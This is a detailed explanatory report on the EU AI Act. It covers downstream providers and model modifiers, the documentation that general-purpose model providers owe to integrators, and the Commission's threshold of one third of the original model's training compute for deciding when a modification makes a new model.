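# Downstream providers and model modifiers under the EU AI Act

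## Who counts as a downstream provider

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Many of the companies it covers have never trained a large AI model. They pay for access to one or download one, then build a product on it, such as a customer-service chatbot or a research assistant for bank analysts. Under the Act, such a company is a "downstream provider". The term also covers some less obvious companies, including the large AI developers themselves, and is easily confused with other roles that carry heavier duties.

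### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission explains the difference in its FAQ by citing recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. A model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a website where people chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 model is a system.

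The duties for a system depend mostly on its purpose. A system that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" and must meet detailed requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight. The supplier of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Most systems face no requirements; the Commission put the share at 85% when it prepared the law. The duties for a model depend on how broad and powerful it is.

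*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online copy of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) later added one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. A model trained with ten times that much compute, but only to transcribe speech, is not general-purpose because it performs one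 narrow task. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading.

General-purpose AI models with systemic risk are a smaller class whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of these models have the ordinary duties and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

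### "Provider" and "placing on the market"

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or, for a system, puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for it. If company A commissions a model from company B and then markets it, the European Commission treats A as the provider. If A uploads its model to a repository that company C runs, A is still the provider, not C.

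"Placing on the market" means first supplying a model or system on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company can supply a model through an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), as a download, or as a copy on a customer's own servers. It can also place a model on the market by building it into a public chatbot or mobile app, even if no one outside the company receives the model itself. "Putting into service", a term the Act uses only for systems, means supplying a system for first use to the deployer (the organisation that will use it) or starting to use it oneself. The Act applies to companies that supply the EU market, wherever they are based. A company based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before supplying a general-purpose model there, though providers of certain open-source models are exempt.

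### Article 3(68), clause by clause

A downstream provider must first be "a provider of an AI system, including a general-purpose AI system". A firm that only uses a chatbot bought from someone else does not qualify, because it is a deployer. General-purpose AI systems are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, so the definition covers the maker of a broad chat assistant as well as the maker of a narrow tool.

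The system must integrate "an AI model", which need not be general-purpose, so a company that builds on a small specialised model also meets the definition. The company gains little from this, because the Act's right to documentation from the model's provider covers only general-purpose models.

Under the last clause of the definition, the origin of the model does not matter. The model may be "provided by themselves and vertically integrated", or another entity may provide it "based on contractual relations". A laboratory that trains a model and sells its own chat assistant built on it is therefore a downstream provider of its own model. This surprises people because "downstream" suggests a company separate from the developer. The reference to contractual relations makes it less clear whether the definition covers systems built on models that anyone can download for free. However, a licence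 is arguably a sufficient contract, and because the clause opens with "regardless of whether", it seems intended to widen the definition rather than add a condition.

A company that builds an AI system on its own model has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. Under Recital 97, when a provider puts its own general-purpose model into its own system and supplies that system, the model counts as placed on the market, and the model obligations apply "in addition to those for AI systems". Without that rule, a developer could avoid the model duties by never selling the model separately. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out an exception with three conditions, all of which must hold. The company must use the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use must not affect people's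 rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk. A firm that trains a modest model to tidy its internal meeting notes could qualify, but not if it uses the same model to decide which customers get credit.

### Modifiers, and new providers of high-risk systems

Companies tend to mix up the downstream provider with two other roles.

| Role | What the company does | Basis | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
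| Downstream provider | Builds an AI system that contains a model | Article 3(68) | Duties for the system |
| Downstream modifier | Changes another company's general-purpose AI model | Commission guidelines | Duties for the modified model, if the change is significant |
| New provider of a high-risk system | Rebrands, repurposes or substantially modifies an AI system | Article 25(1) | Provider's duties for a high-risk system |

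A company can hold one or more of these roles. A firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on additional data) and publishes the result without building a product is a modifier, not a downstream provider. It becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

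Article 25 concerns systems, and the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* allows a contract to allocate the duties differently in the case of rebranding.

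Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Practitioners often use the term for general-purpose models as well, although the Act does not, and this is one source of confusion.

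CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several cases. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research organisation whose members include Apple and Microsoft, both of which gave support or input to the series. In the clearest case, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends a job description and a batch of CVs through an API with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. Changing the system's purpose is enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk system, although nobody has technically altered the model or the chat system.

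The case is harder if the same company gives all its staff a general assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs while ranking the candidates by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to count, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The definition of substantial modification also works badly for general-purpose systems, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. As of June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these points.

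### A chatbot on someone else's model

The most common arrangement is probably a firm that sells chatbots under its own brand using a model it did not train. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example, an unnamed IT service company that sells a platform running several chatbots on GPT-4. Customers can ask general questions or query their own company's documents. The firm writes the instructions that steer each bot and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. It does no training, but it was unsure whether building custom bots and selling them under its own name made it a model provider, and whether the 2 August 2025 deadline for model providers' duties applied to it.

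The firm is a downstream provider because it supplies a system under its own name that integrates OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI, not the firm, is the provider of the model because it developed GPT-4 and put it on the market. The branding that worried the firm is on the system, not the model. The firm's prompts and retrieval do not change the model, and they use no training compute, so they do not meet the one-third test.

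The firm did not regard itself as the provider of a high-risk system because it had ruled out high-risk uses in its usage policy and limited them by technical means. This precaution has since become more important. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. If the final guidelines keep that position, a chatbot firm that advertises an assistant for every task could take on high-risk duties through its marketing alone.

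The same article describes a second case with a different outcome. Unique AI, a Swiss company, sells a platform on which banks and insurers build AI agents for work such as investment research. The platform relies on Microsoft and OpenAI products and adds chained prompts, retrieval, and a technique that turns questions into database queries. With a legal opinion from the firm Walder Wyss, Unique AI concluded that it is a distributor rather than a provider in its usual set-up, where it hosts the software for each client. Article 3(7) defines a distributor as a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available.

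The reasons that Endal and colleagues report do not fully support classifying Unique AI as a distributor. Unique AI leaves the language model unaltered and does not train on client data, which is a good argument that it is not a model provider. But a company that leaves a model untouched can still be the provider of a system that contains it, as the IT service company is. The distributor label would fit if Unique AI were passing on someone else's finished system, but it offers a platform with its own workflows, so it seems to do more than that. The companies made both classifications themselves with advisers (in the first case, the compliance company of one of the article's authors), and neither is a ruling by an authority.

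### Becoming a model provider without changing the model

In one situation, described in paragraphs 57 to 59 of the guidelines, a company takes on the model duties for a model it has neither trained nor altered.

Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a general-purpose model to a software firm in Toronto, which builds it into a writing app and sells the app in France. Even if the developer has never offered the model in Europe, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the app is, and the developer is by default the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally stated that nobody may supply or use the model in the EU, or build it into systems meant for the EU market, the Toronto firm is the provider of both the model and the app.

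Without the rule, a model could be in use in the EU with nobody responsible for it, though the rule is hard on the Toronto firm. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its modification, but the firm has modified nothing, so it is not clear that it can rely on that limit. It would seem to owe the documentation, the copyright policy and the public summary of training data for the whole model, and paragraphs 57 to 59 do not explain how it could summarise data it has never seen. If the model is one with systemic risk, the extra duties apply too. The firm has probably also breached its licence. Endal and colleagues therefore say a downstream provider should check, among other things, the upstream provider's position on EU use.

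### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. In Article 3, it reworded only the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies, so the definitions discussed above are unchanged. The three routes in Article 25(1) also remain, but the high-risk requirements behind them now start later, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

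Article 25(2) now sets out in more detail what the initial provider must do when another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the initial provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The chatbot firm's usage policy could therefore protect it a second time if a customer converts one of its bots into a recruiting tool.

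The larger change is to supervision. The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models. The new Article 75(1) also makes its AI Office the sole supervisor of a system built on such a model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group). National authorities still supervise several kinds of these systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems of police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. So a developer that sells a chat assistant built on its own model will usually answer to the AI Office for both, even if it moves the assistant into a subsidiary. An independent firm with a similar chatbot on the same model will normally answer to a national authority.

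## What the model's provider must tell those who build on it

A firm that sells a chatbot or a recruiting tool built on another company's model is responsible for the whole system, including the model. To meet that responsibility, it needs facts that only the model's provider has. *Recital 101* of the AI Act gives this reason for the provider's duty to inform: downstream providers need a good understanding of the model both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal obligations.

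### The duty in Article 53(1)(b)

The duty applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, apart from the exceptions for open-source and older models described below. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model provider to draw up information and documentation for system providers, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must contain at least the items in Annex XII, and it must enable system providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with their own obligations under the Act. A model provider could therefore fill in every item in Annex XII and still fall short, for example if its model performs badly in Finnish and nothing in the documentation would lead a Finnish customer to suspect it.

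The right to the documentation belongs to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model. Since intention is enough, a company can ask for the documentation while it is still comparing models. A deployer that only uses a finished chatbot does not have this right. Going by the wording, a modifier that does not build an AI system does not have it either.

The duty is also "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This reservation comes before both requirements in the sentence, so a model provider could argue that it may withhold even an Annex XII item as a trade secret. But the list would hardly be a minimum if providers could shorten it by claiming secrecy, and Article 53(7) already requires anyone who obtains trade secrets under the article to treat them as confidential. It seems more natural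 to read the article as requiring every Annex XII item, but the text does not settle the point.

### Annex XII, item by item

The European Commission's *Annex XII* has eleven items. Eight describe the model in general, and three concern its elements and development.

| Item | What the provider must describe | What a system builder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Check that the planned product is one the model suits |
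| 1(b) | Acceptable use policies | Learn whether the provider forbids the planned use, such as screening job applicants |
| 1(c) | Release date and methods of distribution | Choose between an API and a download, and see whether the model counts as an older one |
| 1(d) | Interaction with outside hardware and software | Plan connections to databases, search tools or devices |
| 1(e) | Versions of relevant software | Set up a compatible environment |
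| 1(f) | Architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) | Estimate memory needs and running costs, if it hosts the model itself |
| 1(g) | Modality and format of inputs and outputs | See whether the model accepts scanned CVs or only text |
| 1(h) | Licence | Learn whether it may modify, host or resell the model |
| 2(a) | Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | Connect the model to its own software |
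| 2(b) | Modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Work out how many documents fit into one request |
| 2(c) | Type, provenance and curation of training, testing and validation data | Look for gaps or biases that matter to its users |

A paying customer would expect much of this in ordinary developer documentation. The information about training data is probably the most valuable addition, because a builder can't discover it by using the model.

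Annex XII does not require test results, error rates or known failures, so a builder who wants them has to rely on the general requirement that the documentation convey the model's limitations. Annex XII is weaker here than the amended Article 25(2), which expressly mentions failure modes.

### Annex XI and the missing compute figure

Model providers must also keep a fuller file for the AI Office and national authorities, which they hand over only on request. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* overlaps with Annex XII on matters such as intended tasks, architecture and licence, but it requires much more detail about how the provider made the model. It covers the training methods, the reasons for key design choices, the number of data points, how the provider obtained the data, its methods for detecting bias, and the model's energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk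 must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Annex XI, Section 1, point 2(d) requires "the computational resources used to train the model", for example in FLOP, but no item in Annex XII mentions training compute. A modifier applying the one-third test therefore knows how much compute it used itself but has no listed right to the original model's figure, so the guidelines provide a substitute threshold.

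A modifier that also builds a system could argue that the general requirement entitles it to the compute figure, because it cannot comply with its obligations if it cannot tell whether it has become a model provider. That argument might succeed, but the legislators put compute in one annex and left it out of the other, which looks deliberate. A model provider could also object that the figure is a trade secret. The Commission could solve the problem without a new law, since Article 53(6) empowers it to amend both annexes, though only "in light of evolving technological developments".

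### What the Code of Practice adds

The annexes leave open how much detail is enough and how quickly a provider must answer. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) fills some of these gaps. The Code is voluntary, and model providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Endal and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed.

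Signatories must have their documentation ready when they place a model on the market, update it when relevant details change, and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model reached the market. They can use a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which has tick-boxes showing whether each answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The information meant for each recipient sometimes differs greatly.

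| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | Size band | Size band |
| Type, provenance and curation of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
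| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |

The form thus confirms that downstream providers do not receive the training compute figure. A modifier also cannot easily work it out from the other answers. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the amount of training data and a constant factor, but the form gives downstream providers only a range for the parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion, and does not give them the amount of data.

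The band raises a separate legal question. Annex XII requires the "number of parameters", and a range whose top is five times its bottom may not meet that requirement. The band may be a sensible compromise with trade secrecy, but a downstream provider could argue that the Code requires less than the law does.

Withholding the bias measures is harder to justify. The maker of a recruiting tool will have to deal with bias in its own high-risk system, yet under the form only the authorities get the model provider's account of how it looked for bias in the training data. The downstream provider gets the types of data, broad categories of origin such as web crawling or user data, and a general description of how the model provider processed the data. The form is also short. It recommends lengths for seven of the written answers meant for downstream providers, which add up to about 1,100 words.

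A downstream provider that needs more information can ask for it. Signatories must publish contact details for such requests, normally on their websites. They must supply additional information if the downstream provider needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, again subject to trade secrets. They must do so within 14 days of the request, except in exceptional circumstances. This is probably the best way for the maker of the recruiting tool to ask about bias, since it can explain why it needs the answer for its particular system.

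The 14-day limit applies to these additional requests. According to both the form and the European Commission, model providers must make the standard documentation available without waiting for a request. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing all or part of that documentation, but does not require it.

### Open-source and older models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of certain open-source models from the duties to supply documentation and to keep a file for the authorities. The licence must be free and open-source and allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a model whose licence forbids some commercial uses would not qualify. The provider must also publish the parameters, including the weights (the numerical values learned in training), and information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The European Commission adds that the provider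 must not monetise the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, even if they meet these conditions.

A company that builds on an exempt model can count the parameters exactly and test the model on its own machines, which gives it more information than the form would. But it cannot learn from the weights where the training data came from or how much compute the developer used. For the data, it can consult the public summary of training content, which open-source providers must still publish. They must also still have a copyright policy.

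The other large exception is temporary. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues report that the chatbot firm from the previous section struggled to get the required documentation for GPT-4 from OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the firm probably has no enforceable right to the documentation until August 2027. Endal and colleagues concluded that the firm did not need OpenAI's documentation for its own compliance, and the firm decided to keep technical documentation of its own system.

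The delay is more awkward for companies that modify older models. Endal and colleagues point out that a company making a significant change after 2 August 2025 may have a model provider's duties while the original provider still has two years to prepare. They find it unclear how the modifier should meet those duties in the meantime.

### Complaining to the Commission

If a model provider refuses to hand over documentation it owes, a downstream provider can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). The complaint must be reasoned, give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant believes the model provider broke them (ai-act-law.eu).

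The European Commission opened this route in practice on 31 July 2026 by publishing a page, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and a template. The complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, sign the form and email it. The complaint can be in any official EU language and include evidence, such as unanswered requests. It may concern any of the model provider's duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a downstream provider can also object to a missing copyright policy or, for a model with systemic risk, to poor risk management. The Commission promises to examine the complaint confidentially, but its page sets no deadline for a decision.

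Complaining is commercially risky because the channel is not anonymous, and the marketing news site PPC Land notes that the model provider can get access to the file when it exercises its rights of defence. The Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. A small firm that depends on one supplier may decide not to complain about a missing page of documentation. PPC Land observes that before the channel existed, such a firm had little besides its bargaining power, and many firms may still depend mainly on that.

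### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can now request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require a provider to correct problems. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

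The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

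The questions seem to have been mainly about safety and copyright. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described questions about protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) cites a spokesman as saying that the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright. None of these press reports mentions documentation for downstream providers, but Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have drafted "the necessary documentation", which would presumably include it.

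The requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to formal investigations. A provider that ignores a request can receive another and then, Euractiv reports, be fined for not answering.

### What providers hand over in practice

At least two of the largest providers have set up the contact points that the Code requires. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a web form that companies can use to request model documentation. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and has visitors select their role.

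These pages show that a downstream provider has somewhere to ask, but there is no public evidence of how often providers answer within 14 days or how useful the documents are. The difficulty that Endal and colleagues describe comes from a single case in 2025 involving an older model. The public summaries of training data are easier to check, and Euractiv found that many developers had published only cursory information or none. Providers that neglect a public document may well take less care over one that only customers see, although customers can press for it in contract negotiations.

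As of early December 2026, no public report had appeared of a downstream provider lodging a complaint under Article 89(2). This is weak evidence that downstream providers are satisfied, because they have been able to complain for only four months, the Commission treats complaints confidentially, and many widely used models do not yet have to comply.

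## The Commission's position: a third of the original training compute

Many companies fine-tune models that other developers trained, and some publish or sell the result. Recital 97 of the Act states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no recital or article explains how much modification makes a model new. The law firm Orrick points out this gap in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), and the 2026 amendment added no definition. The only official answer is in paragraphs 60 to 71 of the guidelines.

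The European Commission draws an analogy with its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a product can count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Similarly, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the indicative criterion in paragraph 63, a change counts as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

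The legal condition is therefore the significant change, and the one-third test is an indicator of it. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect could still make a company a provider. The Commission's FAQ blurs this by saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The technology news site The Stack reported the test in much the same way. A company that read only the FAQ would conclude that it is safe below the threshold.

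The test applies only to modifiers independent of the original provider. If the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, trains the model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle, however much compute the extra training took.

### Why the line is a fraction

The compute needed to train a large language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out when a modifier compares its own compute with the original. In ordinary cases, a modifier therefore exceeds the one-third threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

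The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifiers of large models would reach a fixed one sooner than modifiers of small models. Fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. When the threshold is a fraction of the original training compute, the size of the model makes no difference.

The threshold still depends on how much data the original model was trained on. The guidelines' annex lists a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and another with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. A modifier of the first reaches the threshold after training on 12 trillion tokens, and a modifier of the second after 4 trillion. It is not obvious that the first model needs three times as much new data before its behaviour changes significantly.

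The Commission thinks a modification of this size should bring duties because it expects the model's properties to change enough to matter to authorities and downstream providers, and the new training data to be extensive enough to raise copyright questions. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also believes that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change that risk.

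### A worked example

For example, training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion FLOP, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which a modifier reaches after training the model on another 5 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning the model on 1 billion tokens, a large set of documents for most businesses, uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/15,000 of the original training compute and 1/5,000 of the threshold.

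The annex also lets a modifier calculate compute from its hardware use, as number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation. The last column below uses the annex's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, which are a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation.

| Further training of the 70-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large fine-tuning job | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | About 240 |
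| Line in the April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | About 8 billion | About 1,900 |
| Fallback line, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 79 billion | About 19,000 |
| One-third test | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | About 1.2 million |

Eight H100s could finish the fine-tuning job in 30 hours. A company would have to run 1,000 of them for about seven weeks to cross the one-third threshold.

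### When the original figure is unknown

Paragraph 64 provides a substitute threshold for when a modifier cannot get the original model's compute figure. The threshold is then a third of 10^23 FLOP if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if it has systemic risk.

These two values are fallbacks, not general thresholds for each class of model. They apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, as the law firm Freshfields correctly states in its summary. Someone who downloads an open model can count its parameters. If the developer has announced the number of training tokens, that person can estimate the original compute with one multiplication, so the fallback does not apply.

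In the example, the fallback threshold is about 79 billion tokens, some 63 times lower than the threshold based on the original model's actual training compute, and 64 H100s would reach it in about 12 days. For an original with systemic risk that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the fallback is five times lower than one third of the actual compute. Apart from unusual cases, such as a model that the Commission has designated despite its low compute, the fallback is never higher than the one-third threshold. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original's training compute and keep a record of the estimate.

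The fallback also brings back the problem the fraction was meant to solve. Because the fallback is a fixed amount of compute, a modifier of a 7-billion-parameter model can use about 790 billion tokens before reaching it, ten times as many as a modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model. If an original provider keeps its figures secret, those who modify its model are also more likely to become providers.

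### The April 2025 draft

The fallback closely resembles the Commission's first proposal. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* proposed fixed thresholds for all modifiers, at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. Each was a third of the corresponding classification threshold, which the draft set at only 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models.

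Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, wrongly describes the threshold as the same in both. The draft set it at a third of another legal threshold, whereas the final text sets it at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this change raised the threshold by a factor of about 630. Even for the smallest models that meet the final compute criterion for general-purpose models, it rose tenfold.

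The draft's wording was also stricter, because a modifier above the threshold was presumed to be a provider. The draft applied the same fixed thresholds to a developer's further training of its own model, but the Commission dropped that idea.

### What counts as training compute

The annex defines training compute differently for the two classes of model. For an ordinary model, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Cumulative compute is also used to determine whether a model belongs in that class. A modifier of a large ordinary model may therefore need to track two totals, one for the one-third test and one for the 10^25 threshold.

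The more detailed rules concern the cumulative figure:

- **Synthetic data.** If a company generates private training data with a model, the compute for generating it counts, including for samples it throws away. If it makes 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data does not.
- **Merged weights.** If a company combines the weights of several models, the training compute of all of them counts. Merging two models that each took 8 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 1.6 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, although the merging itself costs almost nothing.
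- **Distillation.** When a company trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", the compute that went into training the teacher does not count. The compute for generating the outputs seems to count as synthetic data, unless the data is public.
- **Tests and failed experiments.** Evaluations and exploratory research do not count if they improve the model only through what people learn from them.

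The annex does not explain how the rule on merging fits with the one-third test. If a company merges model B into model A, it is unclear whether the compute used to train B counts towards the modification of A. If it does, even a quick merge could make the company a provider.

Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. In the worked example, a 30% error in the original compute alone could put the true threshold anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 trillion tokens. This hardly matters for a company that fine-tunes on a billion tokens, but one that trains on 4 trillion can't be sure whether it has crossed the threshold.

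Reinforcement learning causes a larger uncertainty. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. For ordinary models, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, and it is not clear whether this includes generating the attempts. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. If a company generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, counting the generation more than quadruples the total.

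The cumulative figure is clearer. By analogy with synthetic data, it should include the compute for all the attempts, even the discarded ones. The annex expressly excludes the compute for training a separate reward model for grading.

### Fine-tuning through the provider's API

Many customers never hold the weights of the model they fine-tune. A bank might upload 50,000 sample answers to a model provider, which trains a private version of its model on its own servers and lets the bank use it through an API. The bank chooses the data and orders the training, but the provider carries it out and keeps the resulting weights.

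Under footnote 12 of the guidelines, whether the bank or the model provider is the modifier is assessed case by case. The footnote adds that control over the weights "may be" an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an API as the example. This suggests that the model provider is usually the modifier. In that case, the private version is a later stage of the provider's own model, and the bank takes on no model duties. The bank could not easily document the training anyway. Article 3(3) gives some support to the opposite view, because a company that has a model developed for it can be the provider.

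The AI Office addressed the subject again in a 2026 FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the division of duties may depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. The control factor also favours the bank if the model provider runs the fine-tuned version. For now the question is mostly theoretical, since fine-tuning on 50,000 sample answers uses far less than a third of any large model's training compute.

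### What a modifier above the line must do

For an ordinary model, the duties are fairly light because Recital 109 limits them to the modification. According to the Commission, the technical documentation needs to cover only the changes, and the copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data used for the modification. In the worked example, the modifier would have to summarise its own 5 trillion tokens but not the original 15 trillion. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, unless the open-source exemption applies.

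If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must meet the full duties for models with systemic risk. The FAQ describes a modifier's duties as documenting the modification and does not mention this exception. The AI Office was more explicit in the April draft, where it wanted a new risk assessment of the whole modified model, using whatever information about the original was available.

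Such a modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will meet it. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the duty can arise before training starts. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The modifier may argue that its model does not present systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

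### Modifications that cross 10^25 FLOP

A modification can also push an ordinary model into the systemic-risk class. Under the April draft, the modifier became the provider of a model with systemic risk if the training compute for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew or should have known the original model's figure. The section on modifiers in the final version contains no such rule.

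In most cases this makes little difference. A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold is the provider of the modified model, and the Act's ordinary presumption for models above 10^25 FLOP applies to that model. The annex includes the compute used to train pre-existing weights in the cumulative total, so the modifier would have to notify the Commission under the Act itself.

The gap affects original models just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company uses 1.5 × 10^24 more to modify it. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the modification used only a sixth of the original compute, so the modifier does not meet the one-third test. The original provider's model is below the threshold. On the compute figures alone, neither company has the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

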